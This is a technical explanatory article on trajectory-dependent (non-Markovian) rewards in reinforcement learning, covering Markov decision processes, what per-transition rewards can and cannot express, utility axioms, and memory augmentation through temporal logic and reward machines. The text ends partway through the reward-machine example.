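# Trajectory-dependent reward functions in reinforcement learning and their evaluation

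## Rewarding transitions and rewarding histories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the standard theory, the reward depends only on the latest transition, which consists of the environment's previous state, the action the agent took and perhaps the state that came next. A trajectory-dependent reward also depends on earlier events, up to the agent's whole history. Most papers call such rewards non-Markovian, because a process is Markovian when the odds of what comes next depend only on its present state.

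A standard example is a robot that is rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. The final state looks the same whether or not anyone asked, so the reward has to depend on the history. The example goes back at least to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove.

### The standard model

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a), or R(s,a,s′) if the reward depends on where the agent lands. Neither the transition probabilities nor the reward depends on how the agent got to s. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in the simplest case it gives a probability for each action in each state. Running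 a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

The agent tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards along the trajectory with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

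The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. Returns have a convenient recursive form, since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. The same recursion holds for the values of the best possible policy, and in that form it is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

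The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells and an exit at the right-hand end that gives a reward of 1 on entry. If γ is 0.9, the cell beside the exit has value 1, its neighbour 0.9, and the farthest cell 0.81. These values can be found by working backwards from the exit, one cell at a time, without listing the possible walks through the corridor.

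This shortcut is the main reason MDPs are practical. It works because the current state contains all the information from the past that affects future states and rewards. For the same reason, an agent in an MDP can act optimally without memory or randomness, choosing each action from the current state alone.

Occupancy measures also explain why memory is useless here. The occupancy measure μ(s,a) of a policy is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. Expected return is the sum of R(s,a)μ(s,a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for every policy with memory there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, under a mild condition that always holds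 when γ is below 1.

Their example has a single state and two actions, "loop" and "stop". Suppose a policy loops exactly twice and then stops, with γ = 0.5. Its discounted count is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for loops and 0.25 for stops. The matching memoryless policy chooses each action in proportion to these counts, so at every step it loops with probability 6/7 and stops with probability 1/7. Its expected discounted counts are also 1.5 and 0.25, so the two policies have the same expected discounted return whatever rewards the two actions carry.

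The two policies still behave differently. One always loops twice, while the other sometimes stops at once and sometimes loops ten times. A reward function defined on histories can give them different expected returns, but one defined on single transitions cannot.

### Rewards over histories and scores over trajectories

A history h is the sequence of states and actions up to some moment. A trajectory-dependent reward is a function R(h), which the agent receives step by step as the history grows. Bacchus and colleagues define such a decision process by changing only the reward function of an MDP, so the transition rule stays Markovian.

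A closely related object is a score G(τ), which someone assigns once to a complete trajectory τ. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study the simplest version, a single label of "good" or "bad" at the end. They argue that for a self-driving car or a robot, this label is often easier to supply than a reward at every step. Adding up the rewards from any R(h) along a trajectory gives a score. A score can also be converted back into step-by-step rewards, as shown below.

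The coffee robot can earn less reward if it treats a history-based reward as an ordinary one. Suppose that in each round somebody calls for coffee with probability 0.3. The robot then rolls to the kitchen, where its state is "in the kitchen" whether or not anyone called. Brewing and delivering a cup carries a penalty of 0.2, and a requested cup earns a reward of 1. A robot that remembers the call brews only when somebody asked and averages 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per round. A robot that acts only on its current state has to treat all kitchen visits alike. Always brewing averages 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and never brewing earns 0, so it will learn to brew every time. If the penalty is 0.4, always brewing loses an average of 0.1 per round, so it will learn never to brew, although a robot with a memory could still average 0.18.

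Gaon and Brafman (2019) describe both of these failures in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. The Bellman equation also fails here, because it requires a single value for the state "in the kitchen", which has two possible values depending on what happened before.

This problem also arises in real systems. Murphy cites MineDojo, a project that trains agents in the video game Minecraft on goals in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for its wool. A single frame seldom shows whether the agent has done that, so the project's reward model takes in the most recent stretch of video along with the goal. Murphy gives two separate reasons for this design. The agent has no access to the game's underlying state, and even with access, it can be hard to judge from one transition whether the goal has been met.

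### Four situations that look alike

In all of the following, somebody ends up working with whole trajectories. They call for different remedies.

**The reward depends on the past.** This is the coffee case. The same transition is worth different amounts after different histories.

**The reward is an ordinary sum, revealed late.** Suppose the robot earns a fixed amount for every cup, requested or not, but sees only the day's total. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study learning from such totals in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. The goal is the same and a memoryless policy is still optimal, but that policy is harder to find. Ren and Xie (2026) quantify the difficulty in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, for an agent that learns from a fixed set of logged trajectories. If each trajectory has H steps, the number of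 trajectories the agent needs grows as H⁴, which is more than it would need if it saw every reward. Their worst case has only two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the agent needs the extra trajectories purely because it sees one total instead of H rewards.

**The score is a nonlinear function of the rewards.** Each individual reward is still Markovian. In Ren and Xie's example, a task counts only if every stage succeeds, so the score is the product of the stages' zeros and ones. An agent that instead maximises the average number of successes may well settle for a policy that nearly always fails at least one stage. The product can also be far harder to learn from logged outcomes, since the number of trajectories needed grows as 2^H in the worst case.

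The all-success score doesn't require memory, because after one failure nothing the agent does can change the score, but some other nonlinear scores do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty on the variance. If the penalty is 4 times the variance and the first reward is decided by a fair coin, always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and an objective of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time, for an objective of 1, which no memoryless policy can achieve.

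Variance is a property of the distribution of totals, not of any one trajectory, but a score defined on a single trajectory can have the same effect. If a trajectory scores 1 when its total is exactly 1, an agent that remembers the coin always gets that score, while an agent that doesn't remember it gets the score half the time.

**Part of the state is hidden.** A robot that sees a door in a maze may be in any of several places that have doors. Even if the reward is Markovian in the true state, the agent still needs its history as evidence of where it is now. This setting is called a partially observable MDP. Acting optimally in one means keeping a probability distribution over the possible states and updating it with each observation. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chatbot whose user types "yes",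 which can't be interpreted without the conversation before it. Their formal model lets both observations and rewards depend on the full history, so it covers hidden states as well as history-based rewards.

The distinction between a hidden state and a reward that depends on the past is partly a choice about how to define the state. If "there is an unserved request" were treated as a hidden part of the state, the coffee reward would become Markovian. The practical difference is that a better sensor would solve the maze robot's problem, whereas a camera in the kitchen cannot show whether someone called ten minutes ago. The coffee robot can still track the request exactly, without guessing, because the missing variable in problems like this follows deterministically from what the agent has seen and done, as Gaon and Brafman point out.

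### Every history-based score is a sum of rewards

It might seem that a judgement on a whole trajectory is simply not the kind of thing a reward can deliver, since rewards arrive in instalments. That is wrong. Let u(h) be any utility function over histories, however strange, with the empty history worth 0. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t that follows history h as the change it makes to the utility:

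r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Summing these rewards along a trajectory adds and subtracts each intermediate utility once, which leaves only the utility of the complete trajectory. Suppose an owner values the robot's day so far at 0 after a request, 0 after the brewing, 1 after the delivery, and 0.4 after the robot knocks the cup over on its way out. The rewards are 0, 0, +1 and −0.6, and they sum to 0.4.

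If the owner has only a score G(τ) for finished trajectories, u can stay at 0 until the last step, which makes the final reward the whole score. Any other choice of intermediate utilities gives the same total, because they cancel when rewards are undiscounted. With a discount factor γ below 1, the reward after k steps has to be divided by γ^k to get the same result.

These rewards still depend on the history, but they become Markovian if we define the state as the whole history. The new state after an action is then the old one with the latest events added, so the transitions are Markovian. The reward is a function of the new state, so it is Markovian too. The Bellman equation holds again, with one value for each history. Every reward is Markovian in this sense, so the question of what Markovian rewards can express is only meaningful once we have fixed what counts as a state.

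The drawback of using the history as the state is that the number of states grows exponentially with the history's length. For an agent with 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a table of the value of each action in each state has 40 entries if the state is the current observation. If the state is the history, each step can go in 40 ways, so there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible histories after 20 steps. A computer enumerating a billion of them per second would need more than 10¹⁵ years.

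Rewarding histories also makes learning difficult, which is a worse problem than storage. Learning by trial and error relies on returning to the same state and averaging what follows. A history never recurs within an episode, and a long one hardly ever recurs across episodes, so nearly everything the agent meets is new to it. Bowling and colleagues concede that their reward requires complete memory in general and may be beyond what any bounded agent can compute. But the coffee robot needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact, which doubles its 40 entries to 80, and much of the practical work on history-based rewards is a search for memories that small.

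### When the best action depends on the past

Under the Markov assumption, an agent that knows the current state of an MDP does not need the past to predict how the world will respond to its actions. It may still need the past to choose those actions well if rewards depend on history. Bacchus and colleagues therefore define a policy as a map from histories to actions, even though their transitions are Markovian. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the agent receives one of several grades for each complete trajectory, and the search must likewise include policies with memory because the best policy may need it.

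The world with one state shows this. With only one state, the agent doesn't need to remember anything to predict what its actions will do. Suppose a trajectory scores 1 if the agent loops exactly twice before stopping, and 0 otherwise. The policy that counts its loops scores 1 every time, because it loops on its first two visits to the state and stops on its third. The memoryless policy that earned the same under every per-transition reward succeeds with probability 6/7 × 6/7 × 1/7, or about 10%. The best memoryless policy loops with probability 2/3 at each step and succeeds about 15% of the time.

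## What per-transition rewards cannot express

Much of reinforcement learning rests on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the reward may depend on the whole history, any utility function over histories fits this description. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that, when the states are fixed, some very simple tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest transition.

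### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Whether she can find a suitable reward depends on what counts as a task, and they consider three answers:

- A task can be a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures it if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible expected return from the start state and every other policy earns less.
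- A task can be an order on policies. Alice may rank some as excellent, some as passable and some as terrible, and leave others unranked. The expected returns have to match her order.
- A task can be an order on trajectories of a fixed length. This lets Alice care about how Bob reaches a goal, for instance whether he gets there safely and within thirty steps. The returns of the trajectories have to match her order.

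The policies here are deterministic and memoryless. For all three kinds of task, there are examples that no per-transition reward can capture.

One task that per-transition rewards cannot express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and all four policies are optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell, so every policy is optimal. On a three-by-three grid, that makes 4⁹ = 262,144 optimal policies, including some that move in circles.

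A smaller example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent acts once in s₀ and then once in s₁, and Alice wants it to use each action exactly once. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical "exclusive or". The two trajectories she wants have these returns:

R(s₀,a₁) + γR(s₁,a₂)  and  R(s₀,a₂) + γR(s₁,a₁)

The two she doesn't want have these:

R(s₀,a₁) + γR(s₁,a₁)  and  R(s₀,a₂) + γR(s₁,a₂)

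Both pairs of trajectories contain the same four reward terms, so their returns have the same sum. Suppose both wanted trajectories have the highest possible return, v. Then the returns of the unwanted trajectories also add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, both equal v. The unwanted behaviour is therefore optimal too. Changing γ makes no difference, because it multiplies the same two terms in each pair.

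Alice could try giving a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀ and 1 for a₂ in s₁. One of her wanted trajectories then has a return of 1 + γ, but the other has a return of 0, which is less than that of either unwanted trajectory. She needs the value of an action in s₁ to depend on the agent's action in s₀, which a per-transition reward does not allow.

She could instead require only that every acceptable policy have a higher return than every unacceptable one, without requiring the acceptable ones to tie. This looser standard makes some tasks expressible. Suppose she accepts every policy except the one that chooses a₂ twice. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie also makes the fourth tie with them, but a reward of 1 for each use of a₁ gives all three a higher return than the fourth. The XOR task still can't be expressed, because the returns of its two acceptable policies have the same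 sum as those of its two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable returns can't both be higher.

Abel and colleagues also describe a less interesting failure, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate these policies, because they produce identical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they produce.

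### A test for whether a reward exists

Alice can find these contradictions by computer. Once she knows how the environment works, she can calculate the occupancy measure μ of any policy. The policy's expected return is the sum of R(s,a)μ(s,a), in which only the rewards are unknown. A demand such as "this policy must have a higher expected return than that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Finding rewards that satisfy many such inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

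For a set of acceptable policies, the test goes as follows:

1. Calculate the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each "fringe" policy. A fringe policy is an unacceptable one that differs from some acceptable policy in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same expected return.
3. Require every fringe policy to earn at least ε less.
4. Look for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, those rewards capture the task. If it can't, no per-transition reward does.

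Checking the fringe is enough because improving a policy's action in one state at a time eventually makes the policy optimal. On the way from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable optimum, the last unacceptable policy is on the fringe. It earns at least as much as the starting policy, and the test has already placed it below the acceptable ones, so the starting policy is below them too. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about 10¹² deterministic policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 120 fringe policies in total. In the XOR task, the fringe consists of the two unwanted policies, and the equal sums force ε to be 0.

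The test works only if Alice can use any number as a reward. If she can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward function matches a given order on policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a suitable reward. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, randomly drawn transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

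In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and, most strikingly, as those policies became more different from each other. The second trend fits the XOR example, where accepting two very different policies means also accepting their mixtures. Many more tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and did not have to tie with each other. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The tasks were also random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a task that somebody wants has no suitable reward.

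In a second experiment, they used the test to design a reward. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones, which never step towards the fire and rely on slipping to get past it. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. To design the reward, however, Alice had to know both the acceptable policies and the environment in advance, and people often turn to reinforcement learning because they know neither.

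### The axioms behind a per-transition reward

The linear program gives an answer for one task in one environment. Bowling and colleagues instead ask which preferences a per-transition reward can represent in general. They start with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several histories some probability. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to define rational choice under uncertainty:

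- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Alice prefers one of them or is indifferent. She violates this if she finds some outcomes impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. The chance of getting C instead should not affect how she compares A with B.
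- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. She violates this if no amount of coffee could make up for even the smallest chance of an injury.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these four conditions hold exactly when some utility function u ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. That is enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. For a reward that depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires every transition t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B,

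u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A means t followed by A. Putting the same event before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their ranking, and the shrinkage can't depend on which futures they are.

Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between two gambles, without mentioning utilities. When γ(t) is 1, one gamble is a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and "B", and the other is a fair coin toss between "t, then B" and "A". Both give Alice A half the time, B half the time and t half the time. They differ only in which future t precedes, and the condition requires Alice to be indifferent to that. For other values of γ(t), the coin is weighted.

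Their theorem is that all five conditions hold if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with the empty history worth 0. One direction of the proof is short. Let A be the history h and B the empty history. The fifth condition becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and naming u(t) the reward r(t) gives the result. This is the same recursion that makes the Bellman equation work, except that the discount may differ between transitions. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ(t) of 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

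The preferences of the coffee robot's owner violate the fifth condition. Making coffee is worth 0.8 after a request and −0.2 without one, while doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases. Let d be the utility of making coffee minus the utility of doing nothing, each considered on its own. The condition requires γ(request) × d = 0.8 and γ(no request) × d = −0.2. No d satisfies both, because neither γ can be negative. The XOR task violates the condition in the same way, since changing the first action reverses which second action is better.

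It is tempting to think that a preference satisfies the fifth condition whenever the past doesn't affect which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that this is not quite right. They call a preference memoryless if Alice can ignore the past when she compares lotteries that start from the current state. Together with the first four conditions, this yields two numbers for each transition, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) that scales the value of everything afterwards:

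u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

Suppose the robot scratches its tray, and every cup it serves from then on is worth half as much. Serving is still better than idling, so the robot can choose well without remembering the scratch. But a per-transition reward with a fixed discount can't be 1 for a cup served before the scratch and 0.5 for one served after it, unless the state records the scratch. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, called additivity, to get a sum of rewards in which every multiplier equals 1.

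The discount γ(t) in Bowling and colleagues' theorem plays the same role as the multiplier, but it can't exceed 1. A repair that doubles the value of everything after it is therefore compatible with memoryless preferences but violates the theorem's fifth condition.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

These axioms are hard to check for a practical task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out what per-transition rewards can express for three familiar kinds of task. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies and ask when the expected return of a single reward function gives the same ranking.

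The first family has several objectives, such as safety and speed or the interests of different stakeholders, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on these objectives, a single per-transition reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of the returns. This excludes maximising the lowest return, unless it always comes from the same objective. It also excludes strict priorities, in which a second objective only breaks ties in the first, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit, apart from some trivial cases.

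Per-transition rewards cannot express the worst-off rule for much the same reason that they cannot express XOR. Suppose three policies give two stakeholders expected returns of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Under the worst-off rule, the third is best. Weighting the stakeholders' returns by w₁ and w₂ gives the policies scores of 2w₁, 2w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both.

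The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955. If everyone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem needed a separate proof because a reinforcement learning problem can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

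This result bears on a dispute about whether one reward is enough for artificial intelligence. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, using qualitative arguments and evidence from biology to support multiple objectives. The mathematics supports Vamplew and colleagues on one point, since several rewards can express rankings that a single per-transition reward can't. But it doesn't refute the original proposal, which is about what abilities an agent would develop while pursuing a reward. An agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that captures its designer's wishes badly. Singh and Precup also co-wrote the paper by Abel and colleagues.

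The second family involves risk. Many people would choose a certain 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. With the square root as utility, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. A designer might hope to capture this caution by changing the rewards so that the new return is the square root of the old one.

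Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible if γ is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to work for every sequence of states and actions. If two per-transition rewards rank all these sequences in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Their proof uses the condition on γ to ensure that mixing two transitions in the right pattern can give any return between the two extremes, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. They don't know whether the result fails for smaller γ, but practitioners nearly always use values well above 0.5.

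There is an exception when only some trajectories are possible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the designer can assign any total reward to each endpoint, though each state already records the whole history.

The third family is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent *could* do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which requires the agent to avoid states from which it couldn't return, whether or not it ever goes back. In any one environment, a designer can express this with an ordinary reward by listing all the states from which a return is possible and penalising the rest. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because the designer must already know the environment to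 draw up the list.

A reward that depends on history has the same problem. Suppose a robot walks through a door and never turns round. Its trajectory is the same whether or not the door locked behind it, so any score based only on the trajectory must be the same. Skalse and Abate suggest having the agent learn, alongside its main task, how well it could return to the start from each state, and using that estimate to calculate the reward. They describe the method but have not tested it.

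### Tasks beyond any trajectory reward

Some rankings of policies cannot be expressed by any trajectory score, even within a single environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each ordered pair, they establish whether, in every environment, the first can express every ranking of memoryless policies that the second can. The table below shows some of the limits they find. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "eventually the door opens" or "the light stays on until noon".

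| Way of specifying the objective | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted rewards, even with a finite memory of the past | All policies that eventually reach the goal tie, however slow they are, and rank above one that never does |
| A formula in linear temporal logic, which each trajectory either satisfies or violates | A strict order of three deterministic policies in an environment without chance |
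| Long-run average reward | A preference about something that happens only early on |
| Any score on complete trajectories | A preference for succeeding at least half the time, with indifference above that |

Discounted rewards cannot express a preference for reaching a goal eventually, because a tiny change in a policy can change its expected discounted return only slightly. Suppose the agent sets off for the goal with some probability at each step. If that probability is one in a million, the agent will still get there eventually, but if it is zero, it never will. The chance of eventually reaching the goal therefore drops from one to zero when the per-step probability reaches zero, and a discounted return cannot match that sudden drop.

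The limit on trajectory scores comes from taking their expected value. If success scores a and failure scores b, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of pa + (1 − p)b. When a is greater than b, this keeps rising as p rises, so it can't level off at one half. For the same reason, trajectory scores can't express a preference for keeping the chance of an accident below some limit when it doesn't matter how far below.

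Constraints on averages can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the expected cost of damage at or below 1. A fast route earns 3 with damage of 2, and a slow one earns 1 with no damage. The company has to choose the slow route because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the trip happens at all. The fast route's expected damage falls to 1, which is allowed, and it earns 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the slow route. The company now prefers the fast route, although the only change was adding the same chance of no trip to both options. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constraints can also violate continuity.

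The variance penalty from the previous section also breaks independence. A certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1, but the even gamble between them scored only 0.5, worse than a certain 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty in their variance example to the fifth axiom and suggest a richer state. A richer state would let the agent follow the best policy, but expected rewards would still not reproduce the full ranking, because it violates independence.

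Subramani and colleagues also found that any score on trajectories can be written as a function of a single discounted return of ordinary rewards. If the rewards are chosen so that no two trajectories have the same return, the return identifies the trajectory and the function can look up its score. Such an arbitrary lookup would be impractical to optimise. The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms they compared is practical to optimise in general, so greater expressive power is not in itself a reason to prefer one.

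### Do these limits matter?

One reply is that these limits depend on a poor choice of state. To make the agent always move in the same direction, a designer can add its first direction to the state and penalise any move that differs from it. This addition has five possible values, one for each of the four directions and one for "not moved yet", so a grid with 9 cells needs 45 states. Similarly, the state must record the first action in the XOR task and the request in the coffee robot example. Bowling and colleagues, as well as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, recommend adding this kind of information to the state.

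Adding memory to the state lets per-transition rewards express tasks that depend on the past. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the states fixed, so their result is about what a reward can express without added memory. But adding memory means someone has to work out what the agent should remember, and the agent has more states to learn about. Memory also won't reveal whether a door the robot never tried was locked, or turn a limit on the probability of an accident into a score for each trip.

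Another reply is that a reward only has to make the right policy optimal, not rank all the others correctly. This is trivial for any deterministic memoryless policy, because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a reward of +1 for doing what the policy would do and −1 for anything else makes it optimal. This method doesn't work if the desired policy needs memory or randomness. For example, no per-transition reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

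Such a reward also has two practical problems. Writing it down requires already knowing the right policy, which leaves the agent nothing to work out. And in a complicated environment, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward's ranking of imperfect policies matters. Suppose one policy makes ten harmless detours and another makes a single mistake that wrecks the robot. If rewards are undiscounted and all other steps match the desired policy, the first policy loses 20 points under the +1/−1 reward and the second loses only 2.

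Skalse and Abate argue that, because optimal policies are hard to find, a reward should rank all policies correctly. This requirement is too strong, since training will never come near most policies, and a reward that misranks two terrible ones may do no harm. They leave open the more useful question of how much worse off a designer would be with the best available per-transition reward.

A different objection targets the axioms. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are separate from how they pursue them. This is a good answer when the violations are mistakes, but people still make some of these choices after thinking carefully.

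A mother has one sweet and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. By the independence axiom, if she is indifferent between the two outcomes, she should also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss. She isn't, because she cares that each child had a chance.

A score on trajectories can favour a fair lottery without violating independence, which a score on final outcomes cannot do. If the history includes the coin toss, "toss, then the sweet goes to Ann" is a different history from "the sweet goes to Ann" and can be valued more. But the toss has to appear in the record. If the agent randomises internally and the record shows only who got the sweet, no trajectory score can distinguish a fair lottery from favouritism. The designer also cannot put everything that anyone might care about into the history.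 If histories could include every fact about what might have happened, any apparent violation of independence could be explained away, and the axiom would rule nothing out.

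## Turning history into state

The coffee robot needed to remember only one extra fact, whether somebody had asked for coffee. The same repair works for any reward that depends on the past. The designer chooses a memory m, a starting value for it, and a rule for updating it after each transition:

m′ = f(m, s, a, s′)

The reward then becomes an ordinary function of the augmented state (s, m), the action and the next state. The next memory depends only on the current memory and the latest transition, so the augmented process is an MDP, just as when the whole history served as the state. Any standard learning algorithm can run on it unchanged.

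The memory has to contain enough information to compute both the reward and its own next value. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever a light was on two steps ago. The memory has to record whether the light was on two steps ago, which determines the current reward, and whether it was on one step ago, which will determine the reward at the next step.

### Deriving the memory from a formula

Bacchus and colleagues called an MDP with history-based rewards a non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) and looked for a way to construct the memory automatically. In their method, the designer writes each reward as a formula in a temporal logic about the past. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has the operators "previously" (true one step ago), "once" (true at some point so far), "always" and "since".

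The formula "coffee arrives now, and previously there had been no delivery since a request" rewards the coffee robot only for its first delivery after a request. The simpler formula "coffee arrives now, and once there was a request" would reward every delivery after a single request. Designers can also attach separate rewards to several formulas. If they reward delivery within one step, within two and within three, a robot that delivers in one step collects all three rewards, while one that takes three steps collects only one.

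The algorithm works out what to remember by tracing each reward formula back to what must have been true one step earlier. For example, the reward "the door is open now and the light was on two steps ago" requires that, at the previous step, the light had been on one step before. One step further back, it requires that the light was on. The algorithm collects these conditions as facts that could matter, then works forwards from each possible starting state, creating only the augmented states that the agent can reach.

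One door and one light give four ordinary states, but the light example needs 12 augmented states. When the door is closed, the agent can't earn the reward now, so it needs to remember only the light's setting one step ago, which gives two versions of each of the two closed-door states. When the door is open, both earlier settings matter, which gives four versions of each of the two open-door states.

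The size of the memory depends much more on the formula than on the length of the history. "Once" needs a single bit, however long ago the event happened. "The light was on n steps ago" needs 2ⁿ memory states, because every pattern of the last n settings leads to a different sequence of future rewards. For n = 20, that is more than a million states, and no algorithm can use fewer.

A formula that is either true or false also tends to leave the agent without feedback until it finishes the task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces true and false with degrees of satisfaction, so the resulting monitor can give a reward at every step. In the paper's experiments, these monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments.

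### Reward machines

The designer can also specify the memory directly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue that since somebody has to program every reward function, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine is a finite automaton, with a fixed number of states that it moves between as it reads events. A labelling function takes the latest transition (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that just happened, such as "coffee" or "office".

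Their standard example is an ordered task in a grid of rooms: pick up coffee, then bring it to the office, without stepping on any of the decorations. The machine starts in a state that we can call "no coffee". The event "coffee" moves it to "has coffee". From there, "office" ends the episode with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with nothing. Here is what happens to an agent that wanders into the office too early:

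| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | no coffee | 0 |
| 2 | none | no coffee | 0 |
| 3 | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | none | has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | office | finished | 1 |

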